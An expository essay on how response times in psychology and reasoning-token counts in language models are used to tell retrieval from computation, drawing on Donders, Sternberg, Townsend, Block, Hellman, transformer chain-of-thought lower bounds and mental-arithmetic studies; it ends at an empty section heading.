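# Response times and token counts as evidence of retrieval or computation

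## Retrieval, computation and the measurement of processing cost

Response times and token counts measure how much processing comes before an answer. Response time is the interval between presenting a problem and getting a reply, and psychologists have used it since the 1860s to work out what happens in the mind during that interval. Large language models produce text one small unit (a token) at a time, and researchers now use the number of tokens a model writes before its answer in much the same way. Both groups often want to learn whether a person or a model recalled an answer from memory or worked it out.

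One child given the sum 6 + 3 writes "9" because she has heard the answer often enough to remember it, while another starts at six and counts seven, eight, nine. A teacher who sees only the worksheet cannot tell which child did which, because memory and counting give the same result when both are done correctly. Similarly, a taxi driver may recall a whole sequence of turns from last week's trip or work one out from her knowledge of the streets, and the passenger travels the same roads either way.

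Retrieval here means producing an answer, or a whole plan, by finding a stored one that matches the problem. Computation means producing it through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. Computation includes both following a known procedure and searching. A child who is counting follows a known procedure step by step. A larger problem takes her longer, but she always knows what to do next. A driver in a strange town has no such procedure, so she has to search by generating possible turns, comparing where they lead and rejecting the bad ones. Searching for a plan usually involves means-end inference, which is working out which actions would bring about a goal, as opposed to recalling a plan that once did.

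The Tower of Hanoi puzzle separates these cases. It has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the right peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. All the other discs must be on the middle peg before the largest can move to the right peg, and then they must all move on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

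A solver can complete the three-disc Tower of Hanoi by recalling a memorized list of seven moves that begins "left to right, left to middle, right to middle". That list does not solve the four-disc puzzle, but a solver who follows a general recipe can complete the puzzle with any number of discs. In one such recipe, she moves the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc on every even-numbered move. The direction depends on whether the number of discs is odd or even. She never compares alternatives, and she doesn't need to understand why the recipe works.

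Someone with neither a list of moves nor a recipe must search. If she has noticed only that moving the same disc twice in a row is wasteful, she still faces up to 16 sequences of seven moves with three discs, and up to 256 sequences of fifteen moves with four. All three solvers can solve the puzzle with identical moves. Fifteen moves take longer to make than seven, even for someone reciting a list, so the measure of interest is the time before the first move.

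### Timing a mental step

Mental chronometry, the study of mental processes through their duration, grew out of work on nerves. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast a signal travels along a frog's nerve. He stimulated the nerve at two points, one further from the muscle than the other, and took the difference in the muscle's delay as the time the signal needed to travel the extra distance. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders wanted to time thought by a similar subtraction. In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), he observed that a whole reaction, from stimulus to signal, could take as little as a ninth of a second. After allowing for the time signals spent in the nerves, he could conclude that the mental part took less than a tenth of a second, but he could not set a lower limit.

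Donders's solution was to insert an extra mental step and measure how much longer the reaction took. In one experiment a person called out a vowel and Donders repeated it as fast as he could, while a rotating drum recorded both sounds. He took 0.201 seconds on average when he knew beforehand which vowel was coming, and 0.284 seconds when it could be any of five. He attributed the 0.083-second difference to recognising the vowel and choosing the matching response. The Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes the three tasks in his full design. A simple task has one light and one button. A choice task has two lights, each with its own button. A go/no-go task has two lights and one button, which the subject presses for only one of the lights, so she must tell the lights apart but doesn't have to choose between responses. Subtracting simple time from go/no-go time gives the time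 for telling the lights apart, and subtracting go/no-go time from choice time gives the time for choosing a response.

The subtraction works only if inserting a step leaves every other step unchanged. Donders had noticed this weakness in the work of Helmholtz, who timed people's reactions to touches at different distances from the brain and assumed that the brain's share of the time stayed constant. Donders objected that signals entering the brain at different points, and processed differently there, would hardly take exactly the same time. A century later Sternberg named the assumption pure insertion, and Pachella (1973) reviewed how well it had held up in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*. Howard Egeth and a colleague ran a letter-classification task in a choice version and a go/no-go version, and found the same pattern of times in both, though go/no-go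 was faster. When Egeth's group tried a somewhat different letter task, the patterns diverged sharply, apparently because removing the choice of response had changed the rest of the processing. An experimenter cannot tell from a single subtraction whether this has happened.

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Saul Sternberg, then at Bell Laboratories, showed people between one and six digits, waited two seconds, and then showed a test digit. Subjects pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. Average response time rose almost linearly, by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, and a straight line accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance in the averages. A second experiment, in which each subject kept the same list for a long run of trials, gave 38.3 milliseconds. Corbin and Marquer, in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, cite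 a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item from Sternberg's 1975 review.

Sternberg found that response time rose in a straight line with the number of remembered digits, and concluded that people compare the test digit with them one after another. The line was equally steep for "yes" and "no" answers. If subjects had stopped at the first match, they would have searched on average only about half the list for a "yes", and the "yes" line would have risen half as fast, so he inferred that the scan runs to the end even after a match. Pachella pointed out that the design amounts to repeated subtraction, in which the time for a list of two is subtracted from the time for a list of three, and so on for longer lists. If adding a comparison disturbed the others, the successive differences would probably not be equal. The straight line is therefore a check on pure insertion, the assumption that a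 step can be added without changing the others, though it can detect only disturbances that alter the timing.

Sternberg considered a rival account in which all the comparisons start together and the subject responds when the slowest has finished. Responses would then also be slower for longer lists. He calculated the largest increase that independent parallel comparisons could produce and found that his data exceeded it, but theorists later proved that other kinds of parallel process can reproduce the straight line. Sternberg has not given up the serial account, and in 2016 he published *In defence of high-speed memory scanning*.

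The experiment also suggests that retrieval does not always produce flat response times. Sternberg's subjects only had to consult memory, yet they took longer when it held more, because they had more items to search through. In arithmetic or planning, by contrast, the experimenter makes the problem larger without changing the solver's store of facts, so retrieval should take about the same time at every problem size.

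In 1969 Sternberg proposed another technique, the additive-factors method, which does not insert or delete steps. The experimenter keeps one task and varies two features of it. If the features slow separate stages of processing, their effects on response time should add up. If they act on a shared stage, the effect of one will usually depend on the level of the other. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) discusses an example in which people named the colour in which a word appeared. Pale colours slowed them, as did words that named a conflicting colour. The conflict slowed them by about the same amount for pale and strong colours, which fits one stage for identifying the colour and another for finding and saying its name. Sternberg adds that such a result raises confidence in separate stages without proving them. Other models also predict additive effects, though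 in all those he knew of, the effects still came from distinct processes.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, warns that when these methods are used, a change in conditions must keep the process qualitatively the same. If the change replaces one operation with another, the experimenter is comparing two processes instead of dividing one into its parts. Changing the size of a problem can easily do this. A child may retrieve the answer to 2 + 2 from memory but count to solve 8 + 5, and studies of mental arithmetic suggest that many people mix methods in this way.

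### Reading a slope and an intercept

A cost profile is a curve showing how processing cost changes with some property of the problem, usually its size. The invented times below, in milliseconds, are for three people solving the same problems at four sizes.

| Problem size | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 960 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 940 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 950 | 2,200 | 2,200 |

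Ben's times go up by 400 milliseconds for each unit of size, which is the slope of his line. Extending the line back to size zero gives an intercept of 600 milliseconds, which covers whatever he does once per problem regardless of its size, such as reading it and pressing a key. Sternberg interpreted his own intercept of 397.2 milliseconds in this way. If Ben is counting, the slope is an estimate of his time per count.

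Ana's best-fitting line is almost flat, with a slope of −2 milliseconds, as expected if she remembers the answers. Cleo's times increase by 200, then 400, then 800 milliseconds, as they would if each extra unit of size doubled the number of alternatives she has to examine. A straight line fitted to her times has a slope of 460 milliseconds and still accounts for 92 per cent of the variance, so an analyst who looked only at the quality of the fit might miss the unequal increases and take her for a slower version of Ben.

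The shape of the response times across problem sizes is much more informative than their level. Cleo answers the smallest problem faster than Ana, even though by hypothesis Cleo is searching and Ana is remembering. Averages can also mislead. Suppose Ben started to recall the answer on half his trials, always in 950 milliseconds, and kept counting on the other half. His average slope would drop to 200 milliseconds, though nothing he does takes 200 milliseconds.

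### Tokens in place of seconds

A token is a word or part of one. A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run passes through the same stack of layers, so the amount of calculation per token is roughly constant. It increases slowly as the text gets longer and varies with the design of the model, but it does not increase when the next token is harder to work out. To do more computation before giving an answer, an ordinary model therefore has to write more tokens.

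Reasoning models routinely write a reasoning trace before the answer. The trace may contain intermediate results, attempts and corrections, and may run from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. Models learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems with answers that a program can check, lets it make many attempts, scores each attempt, and adjusts the network so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. In the basic form of this training, the score depends only on the final answer, so the trace can take whatever form happened to accompany right answers. A model could come to write at length whenever a problem resembles the hard ones it met in training, whether or not the extra text helps it reach the answer.

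Many providers also offer an effort setting, often low, medium or high, meant to change how long the model reasons. Some systems limit the number of tokens, and others use a model trained to adjust the length of its reasoning to the setting. An experimenter comparing response times or token counts across problems has to hold the setting fixed, since otherwise she cannot tell whether a difference comes from the problem or the setting.

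Researchers prefer token counts to waiting time because waiting time also depends on the hardware and, on a shared server, on how many other customers are sending requests. A 2,000-token trace may take a few seconds on one machine and a minute on another, but its token count is the same on both. Developers of open models publish the network itself, so a researcher can run the model on her own machines, keep the full trace and count the tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Providers of closed models usually withhold the raw trace. They return the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, and the number of reasoning tokens, which they also use for billing. An outsider cannot check that number or see whether the tokens went on new steps or on repeating earlier ones.

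Token counts differ from response times in ways that affect how to interpret a slope. Tokenizers divide text differently, so a slope of 50 tokens in one model and 80 in another need not mean that the second model does more computation. Longer numbers also generally take more tokens to write, so a model that merely copies the problem into its trace will show a small slope without calculating anything. As Pachella explains, psychologists treat a response time as the least time a subject needs to answer correctly, and they instruct subjects accordingly. Sternberg used feedback and payoffs to make his subjects fast as well as accurate, and he dropped the trials on which they made errors, about 1 per cent of the total. A reasoning model is under no comparable pressure to stop early unless its developer penalises length, so it may reach the right answer in the first tenth of its trace and spend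 the rest checking.

### The profiles one would expect

With these cautions, we might expect each of the three processes to have its own profile. In the table, "practice" for a person means repeated work on the same problems. The nearest equivalent for a language model is how often those problems appeared in its training.

| Process | As problems grow | With practice | On new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
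| Retrieval | Roughly flat | Cost falls early, then settles | No stored answer, so the solver fails or switches to another process |
| Running a known procedure | Rises in step with the number of operations in the recipe | Each step gets cheaper for a person, and the slope shrinks | About the same as on familiar problems of equal size |
| Search | Often rises steeply, and varies a lot between attempts | Falls sharply once the solver finds a recipe or remembers the solution | At its highest |

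A steep response-time curve is not enough to show that a solver is searching. Someone who mentally rehearses the whole Tower of Hanoi recipe before touching a disc goes through 7 steps for three discs, 15 for four and 31 for five, so her thinking time roughly doubles with each added disc even though she never considers an alternative. Practice effects are also ambiguous. If a person's slope shrinks over a week of training, she may be counting faster, or she may be remembering more answers and counting out the rest at her old speed.

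## Formal arguments about inferring a process from its cost

A known process predicts a cost profile, but an experimenter has to infer the process from the profile. Counting, for example, produces a cost that rises in a straight line, but an experimenter who sees such a line can infer counting only as confidently as they can rule out other plausible processes that would produce it. Mimicry occurs when one process produces the cost profile of another, and its mathematics grew out of the dispute over Sternberg's memory experiment.

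### How a parallel process can copy a serial one

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why a process that compares every remembered digit at once could also produce Sternberg's straight line. Similarly, if four pots of water each need five minutes at full gas, heating them one after another takes twenty minutes, and so does heating them all at once on a supply that gives each ring a quarter of full gas.

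Mental steps vary in length from trial to trial, so the proof has to treat their durations as random. Suppose the probability that a comparison finishes in the next instant is the same however long it has already lasted, so its duration follows an exponential distribution. If comparisons finish at a rate of v per second, the average time is 1/v seconds for one comparison and n/v seconds for a serial process with n items.

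Now suppose a parallel process divides the same capacity v equally among its unfinished items. While k items remain, each finishes at rate v/k, so the next completion occurs at rate k × v/k = v. The wait for that completion therefore has the same distribution as the duration of a single serial comparison. When an item finishes, the process divides its capacity among the rest, and because the exponential distribution has no memory, the time already spent on them doesn't affect the next wait. The total time for either process is thus the sum of n independent waits with the same distribution. The two totals have the same mean, n/v, and the same full distribution, so an experimenter could not tell the processes apart from any number of recorded finishing times.

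The sum changes if capacity is unlimited, so that each item proceeds at rate v no matter how many others there are. With k items left, the next completion arrives at rate kv and takes 1/(kv) on average. The total is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)/v, which grows more and more slowly. With 1/v set at Sternberg's 38 milliseconds per digit, the average times in milliseconds are:

| Items | One at a time | All at once, shared capacity | All at once, unlimited capacity |
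|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

Sternberg's calculation ruled out processes like the one in the last column, but not processes like the one in the middle column. Several theorists proposed limited-capacity parallel models around 1970, and later in the decade Townsend and Dirk Vorberg separately proved that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. A serial process can also mimic a parallel one. If it works faster when more items remain, at rate kv while k items are left, it reproduces the last column exactly.

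Townsend points out that the equivalence holds between mathematical descriptions. A parallel machine built of gears or neurons still runs in parallel, even when this measurement cannot show that it does. A rising line does show that capacity is limited somewhere. A flat line, or under some conditions one that rises ever more slowly, is much better evidence of parallel processing than a straight rising line is of serial processing. He complains that researchers had paid too little attention to this difference, and that many had gone back to treating any straight rising line as proof of serial search.

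### Measurements that can separate them

Townsend's remedy is to change the experiment. One method resembles Sternberg's additive-factors design: the experimenter slows two parts of the task separately and together. Suppose each of two parts, A and B, normally takes 100 milliseconds, and 200 when something slows it, such as faint print. The response times in milliseconds would be:

| Process | Neither slowed | Only A slowed | Only B slowed | Both slowed |
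|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 200 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Both at once, respond when both finish | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Both at once, respond when either finishes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the serial process, slowing B adds 100 milliseconds whether or not A is slow. In the second process, it adds 100 milliseconds when A is fast and nothing when A is slow, because the subject is waiting for A anyway. In the third, it adds time only when A is also slow. Townsend and his collaborators proved that the last two patterns hold generally for parallel processes whose parts run independently.

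Capacity sharing breaks the condition of independence, because finishing A speeds up B. If the two parts draw on a common supply of capacity, the total time depends only on the total amount of work. It comes to 200, 300, 300 and 400 milliseconds, as in the serial row. The process that mimics Sternberg's line can therefore look serial on this test too. To tell it from a serial process, the experimenter needs to know what state the items are in before the process ends. If she interrupts a subject who is reading several letters one at a time, at most one letter should be partly processed. If he was reading them together, several should be, and he should confuse more than one of them with similar-looking letters on the same trial. Even then, she cannot exclude a process that switches rapidly back and forth among the letters.

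Full distributions of response times can show whether a serial process stops after A or goes on to B. The averages cannot, because they show no interaction in either case. At each moment, the experimenter adds the shares of trials still unfinished in the "both slowed" and "neither slowed" conditions, then subtracts the shares for the two conditions with one part slowed. For the serial process in the table, which completes both parts, the result is −1 between 200 and 300 milliseconds and +1 between 300 and 400, and these cancel in the average. A serial process that responds as soon as A is done gives zero throughout. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, treat the stopping rule, capacity and the dependence between parts as properties that researchers have often confused with the choice between serial and parallel.

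These designs have had some success. In pattern-matching experiments that Townsend describes, people seemed to have to compare complex patterns one at a time, but the results suggested that they could compare simple patterns simultaneously.

### Block's lookup table and its timing

Serial and parallel processes both compute the answer, but in a more extreme case of mimicry the machine computes nothing. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. Each time a human judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next sentence. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, yet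 Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because every clever remark came from a programmer. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block estimates that the machine would store around 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because his opponents were proposing a definition of intelligence. An opponent could amend the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid exponential growth of search. Block answers that an opponent who does this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns the system's internal processing.

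He does not consider how fast the machine replies. In a second version of the machine, the stored conversations form a tree, and each sentence from the judge selects a branch, so looking up the next reply takes about as long for a hard question as for an easy one. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a judge with a stopwatch could ask for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, and would be suspicious if both answers took equally long. He uses these two problems to show that fixed or random delays would also give the machine away. McDermott's solution is to store a time for every character of each reply, so that the machine pauses longer before the division and hesitates in the middle of a sentence. The table remains finite because the test lasts an hour and the times are in whole milliseconds. Turing anticipated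 this trick in 1950. In his sample dialogue, a respondent asked to add two five-digit numbers pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives a wrong answer.

Timing therefore gives the machine away only if its designer failed to store realistic delays with its replies. The stored data still has to be produced, but McDermott argues that humans need not write it. In principle, one could start from a program that models a mind and automatically convert it into a table of everything it would say. He takes this to undermine Block's conclusion, because the table would then be an optimised form of a program that might itself count as intelligent. If the delays also came from that program, the judge would be measuring how long a real computation took before the conversation began.

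### Trading memory for time

Computer scientists have worked out how much computation a stored table can replace. In *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Hellman (1980) considers a codebreaker who wants to find a secret key among N possible keys. She can rely almost entirely on computation, trying each key on a text whose encrypted form she knows, which takes up to N operations and almost no storage. Or she can rely almost entirely on retrieval during the attack, having encrypted one fixed text under every key beforehand and stored the N results in order. If she can get the target to encrypt that same text, she finds the key with a single lookup.

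Hellman's method lies between the two. The codebreaker defines a function that scrambles the fixed text under a key and trims the result to the form of another key. Starting from a randomly chosen key, she applies the function t times to produce a chain of keys, and stores only the first and the last. She does this for m starting keys. Later, given the text scrambled under an unknown key, she trims it and applies the function repeatedly until she reaches a stored last key. She then recomputes that chain from its first key, and the key she wants comes just before the trimmed text.

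Longer and more numerous chains cover more keys, until they begin to run into one another, which becomes costly once m × t² exceeds N. She therefore builds about t separate tables, each with a different way of trimming. Altogether she stores m × t entries and performs t² operations per key. Setting both m and t to the cube root of N makes storage and time each equal to N^(2/3). For a million keys, leaving aside constant factors and a modest chance of failure, the costs are:

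| Method | Operations beforehand | Entries stored | Operations per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Chains | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Full table | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Hellman estimated that for the Data Encryption Standard, then the standard American cipher, the method would lower the cost of finding a key from about $5,000 to about $10, after a year of preparation on a $4 million machine. An observer who timed only the search for each key would miss the year of preparation. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988) extend the trade-off to parallel hardware in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, arguing that once many processors share a large memory, doubling the cost of the machine can quadruple the rate at which it solves problems.

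The trade-off also shows that a solver can retrieve part of an answer and compute the rest. Someone who has memorised the seven-move solution to the three-disc Tower of Hanoi can solve the four-disc puzzle by reusing it with the pegs relabelled, moving the largest disc, and reusing it again. She has far less to work out than someone starting from the rules, but more than someone who remembers all fifteen moves. Her thinking time depends on both the size of the puzzle and how much she has memorised.

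### Why a low cost excludes more than a high one

A response time or token count rules out every process that needs more time or tokens than were observed, provided the process would have had to run during the measured interval. A half-second response, for example, rules out any such process that needs more than half a second. The measurement doesn't rule out processes that need less, because any process can be padded. A person who knows the answer can daydream before giving it, a program can run an empty loop, and a reasoning model can write a thousand tokens that have no effect on its answer. A two-minute response is therefore compatible with two minutes of search, with recall followed by hesitation, or with some mix of the two.

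Even a response time or token count below the proven minimum for some method shows only that the solver did not carry out the method's steps, in sequence, during the measured interval. She may have carried them out earlier, as Hellman's codebreaker does, carried out several at once, as in the last column of Townsend's comparison, or guessed. An experimenter can estimate the share of lucky guesses by giving many problems, and can make stored answers implausible by drawing problems from a very large set. There are about 10^20 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, for example, so nobody has memorised all the sums. Parallel steps are harder to exclude, because the experimenter needs to know how much the system can do in a single step, which follows from the design of an artificial network but is largely unknown for people.

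### A minimum length for a reasoning trace

Most language models are transformers, networks that process each position in a text using components called attention heads, which bring forward information from earlier positions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a reasoning trace such a network needs for a given problem. Its simplest case is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing the running answer after each digit. For 10110, it would write odd, odd, even, odd, odd. This method takes N steps for a string of N digits.

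One theorem covers transformers with hard attention, where each head looks only at the single position it scores highest. In these transformers, any trace that gives the correct parity of every string of length N must grow at least in proportion to N, so no method can improve on linear growth by more than a constant factor. The theorem also assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the strings get longer, though the layers may become wider.

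The proof shows that if the trace were too short, some digits could not affect the answer. Amiri and colleagues first fix a portion of the input digits, chosen to draw the heads' attention to them. Each internal value in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining digits, where c does not grow with N. With H heads and L layers, fixing another c × H × L digits per token is enough to settle every token of the trace, including the answer. If the trace grew more slowly than N, a long enough string would still have unfixed digits when the answer was settled. But changing any one digit changes the parity, so the answer would be wrong for some string.

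The result is less obvious than it looks, because a single head can compute whether all the digits are 1 with no trace, by looking for a 0. Every digit matters in that task too, but a single 0 is enough to determine the answer, whereas determining parity always requires the whole string.

In experiments with strings of up to 500 digits, small transformers succeeded when their training traces kept at least roughly every third running answer. Amiri and colleagues also found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote traces that grew at least linearly with the string's length. That growth fits the theorem, but models that pad their traces would show it too. The theorem supports a firmer conclusion about short traces, because a network that meets its assumptions and answers long parity problems after a very short trace must be wrong on some strings.

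These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Theorists have built transformers with other forms of attention that compute parity without any trace, although trained networks struggle to learn parity on long strings. For the more restricted case of a transformer with a single layer and hard attention, *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that applying functions one after another l times takes exactly l reasoning steps.

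He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, drop the assumption of hard attention and ask how often a transformer can be right without a useful trace. Because every pass goes through the same layers, a constant number of passes can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. They call the best accuracy possible under that limit the ceiling of the task. One of their tasks asks for the product of a long sequence of elements from a particular group with 60 members, where each multiplication depends on the result so far. They put its ceiling at 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. Small transformers that they trained without a trace did well on short sequences and fell to the ceiling on long ones, and networks with more layers could handle longer sequences. The claim that the task is hard for ordinary transformers depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory, whereas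 the narrower result of Amiri and colleagues does not.

### Mental scanning and tacit knowledge

No comparable theorem exists for the human mind, so psychologists have had to argue about which measures of resource use reveal a process. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished a model that gives the same answers as a person from one that reaches them in the same way. In a model of the second kind, problems that take people longer must also require more resources, and people's response times and the model's resource use must depend on the same features of the problems. Only the relative amounts have to match, so a program can run a thousand times faster than a person and still meet this criterion.

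Pylyshyn added that response times are evidence about the underlying process only when people's beliefs and goals do not determine them. For example, an actor can pause for as long as his character would need to decide, and the length of that pause reflects what the actor knows about decisions.

He had in mind the mental-scanning experiments that Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser published in 1978. In the best known of them, people memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. They closed their eyes, pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. The seven landmarks gave 21 distances, and response time increased almost perfectly linearly with distance. Kosslyn concluded that mental images preserve distance, so moving attention farther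 across an image takes longer.

In a 1981 paper on the imagery debate, Pylyshyn argued that subjects told to imagine a speck flying across a map had done what the instructions asked. They knew that a longer flight takes longer and could wait accordingly. He called this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use without necessarily being able to state it. The same objection applies to experiments in which people imagine rotating an object. A language model trained to imitate long reasoning traces might likewise learn to produce traces of similar length without learning the reasoning.

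Several experiments supported Pylyshyn. Mitchell and Richman (1980) described the map task to people and asked them to estimate how long each scan would take, and the estimates rose with distance much as Kosslyn's response times had. Pylyshyn reported experiments in which people pictured a similar map but imagined a light going off at one place and coming on at another. In this task, which involved no imagined movement, response time did not depend on distance.

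Kosslyn replied that the tacit-knowledge account was flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact. The 1978 study had also included a control in which people decided whether a landmark was on the map without having to consult their image, and distance had no effect on their response times. Kosslyn took this to show that the distance effect came from scanning an image and not from the way memory stores a list of places. The control does not settle the argument with Pylyshyn, because he would also expect the effect to vanish when nobody asks for a simulated journey.

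Jolicoeur and Kosslyn (1985) tested whether subjects were picking up the experimenters' expectations. They led experimenters to expect a U-shaped curve, with the slowest responses at the shortest and longest distances, but the subjects' response times still rose steadily with distance. This is evidence against the explanation that experimenters unwittingly gave hints, but it does not rule out that subjects relied on their own knowledge of how movement works.

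Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) removed the instruction to scan. They showed people a pattern of dots, took it away, and then showed an arrow on an otherwise empty field. The subjects had to say whether the arrow pointed at a place where a dot had been. They were not told to imagine anything moving and had reason to answer quickly, yet their times still rose with the distance between the arrow and the dot. Pylyshyn later answered that the subjects were looking at a real surface and could have moved their attention across it towards the remembered places. On that account, their times rose because their attention travelled through the space in front of them, not because they were scanning a mental image or imitating the duration of a journey.

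## Response-time experiments on mental arithmetic

Subjects in mental-arithmetic experiments only have to give a quick answer, so unlike subjects in the mental-scanning experiments, they have no imagined journey to act out. They still take longer to answer 4 + 3 than 2 + 1. In almost every study, response times for simple sums rise with the size of the numbers. This is called the problem-size effect, and since the 1960s psychologists have argued about whether it comes from counting, memory or a mixture of both.

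### Counting up from the larger number

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, gave 30 children 21 sums with totals up to five. Each child answered by pressing one of six buttons. Suppes and Groen imagined a mental counter that can jump to any starting number in a fixed time and then go up by one at a time, each step also taking a fixed time. A child could use it to add two numbers in five ways. She could count out both numbers from zero, or she could start at the left-hand number, the right-hand number, the smaller or the larger, and count on the other. For 1 + 4, these methods take 5, 4, 1, 4 and 1 counts.

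The model in which children count up from the larger number fitted their times best. In that model, a child needed 3.26 seconds for everything that did not depend on the sum, plus 0.71 seconds for each count. Suppes and Groen did not conclude that the children were counting this way. Only three of the sums contained neither a 0 nor a 1, so special rules for adding 0 and 1 might have produced much the same times. They also noted that a model in which children look up answers in a mental table could make identical predictions, under suitable assumptions about scanning time.

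In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, Groen and Parkman (1972) tested children of the same age on sums up to 5 + 4. The size of the smaller number again predicted the times best, and each extra unit added about 410 milliseconds. This explanation became known as the min model, because the number of counts equals the minimum of the two numbers. A child counting this way for 2 + 4 thinks "four, five, six". The model predicts that 5 + 2 and 7 + 2 take equally long, and that 5 + 4 takes 820 milliseconds longer than either. Ties (sums of two equal numbers, such as 3 + 3) did not fit the model. The children answered them quickly whatever their size, so Groen and Parkman suggested that they remembered those answers.

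Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only 20 milliseconds per unit. Adults count silently at about one number every 150 milliseconds, and a rate of 20 milliseconds would be fifty numbers a second. Groen and Parkman judged this impossible and concluded that adults retrieve the answers. They still had to explain why times rose at all, since retrieval should take about the same time for every sum.

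### A few slow trials in a fast average

Their explanation was that memory occasionally fails and the adult falls back on counting. Suppose she recalls the answer in 800 milliseconds on 95 per cent of trials. On the other 5 per cent she counts as a child does, which adds 410 milliseconds for each count. If m is the smaller number, her average time in milliseconds is

0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × (800 + 410m) = 800 + 20.5m.

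Her average response time rises by about 20 milliseconds per unit. For 4 + 3, most of her answers take 800 milliseconds and a few take 2,030, so the average is about 862.

The 5 per cent figure comes from dividing 20 milliseconds by 410 milliseconds, and nobody had observed adults counting that often. If they counted at the adult rate of 150 milliseconds per step, they would need to count on about 13 per cent of trials to give the same slope. An average slope cannot separate how often people count from how fast they count. Individual trials are more informative, because if memory fails on only one trial in twenty, the median response time should hardly change as the sum gets larger, while the slowest few responses should get much slower.

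### Why a remembered sum can take longer

If retrieval itself is slower for larger sums, there is no need to assume that adults sometimes count. Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) argued that it is slower. They had adults judge whether completed sums were right, and found that the square of the total predicted response times better than the total itself. Counting should make response times rise linearly with the total, so they proposed that people instead search a mental table of addition facts, which takes longer the further the answer is from the corner at 0 + 0.

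Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) point out in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that this result could support only weak conclusions. Ashcraft and Battaglia tested 12 people, who saw each sum once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Across single-digit sums, the total and its square correlate at 0.966, so a regression can barely separate their effects. In a follow-up with 20 people, response time correlated at 0.78 with the smaller number, 0.74 with the total and 0.78 with its square. Counting up and searching a table therefore fitted the data about equally well.

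Later theories did not assume a table. Siegler and Shrager (1984) proposed that each time a child answers a sum, she strengthens the link in memory between the sum and her answer, whether or not the answer is right. A child who has often miscounted 5 + 3 has links from it to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. Larger sums take more counting, so children make more errors on them and link them to more wrong answers. In the model, the child searches memory for an answer with a strong enough link, and uses another method, such as counting, if she doesn't find one within a certain number of attempts. She therefore retrieves answers to larger sums less reliably and counts more often.

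Hamann and Ashcraft (1986) added that school textbooks contain fewer practice problems with larger numbers, so children form weaker memories of them. Campbell (1995) emphasised interference. In his model, a sum also activates the stored answers to similar sums, which compete with the right one, and this competition tends to be stronger for larger sums. On all these accounts, an adult may take longer over 4 + 5 than over 2 + 1 without counting. On Siegler and Shrager's account, part of the delay would be a lasting effect of counting the adult did at the age of six.

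In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014) told adults to solve some sums from memory, some by counting up and some by decomposition (breaking a sum into easier ones, as in 7 + 3 + 3 for 7 + 6). In half the sums the larger number had two digits, as in 12 + 6. Counting slowed most on these sums, but retrieval slowed too. Hubber and colleagues analysed each person's median time, so an occasional lapse into counting is unlikely to explain the slower retrieval. However, two-digit numbers take longer to read, and the only evidence that people followed the instructions was their own rating of how often they had done so. The experimenters dropped the data of one subject who took far longer when told to retrieve answers than when told to count.

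### Averaging over strategies

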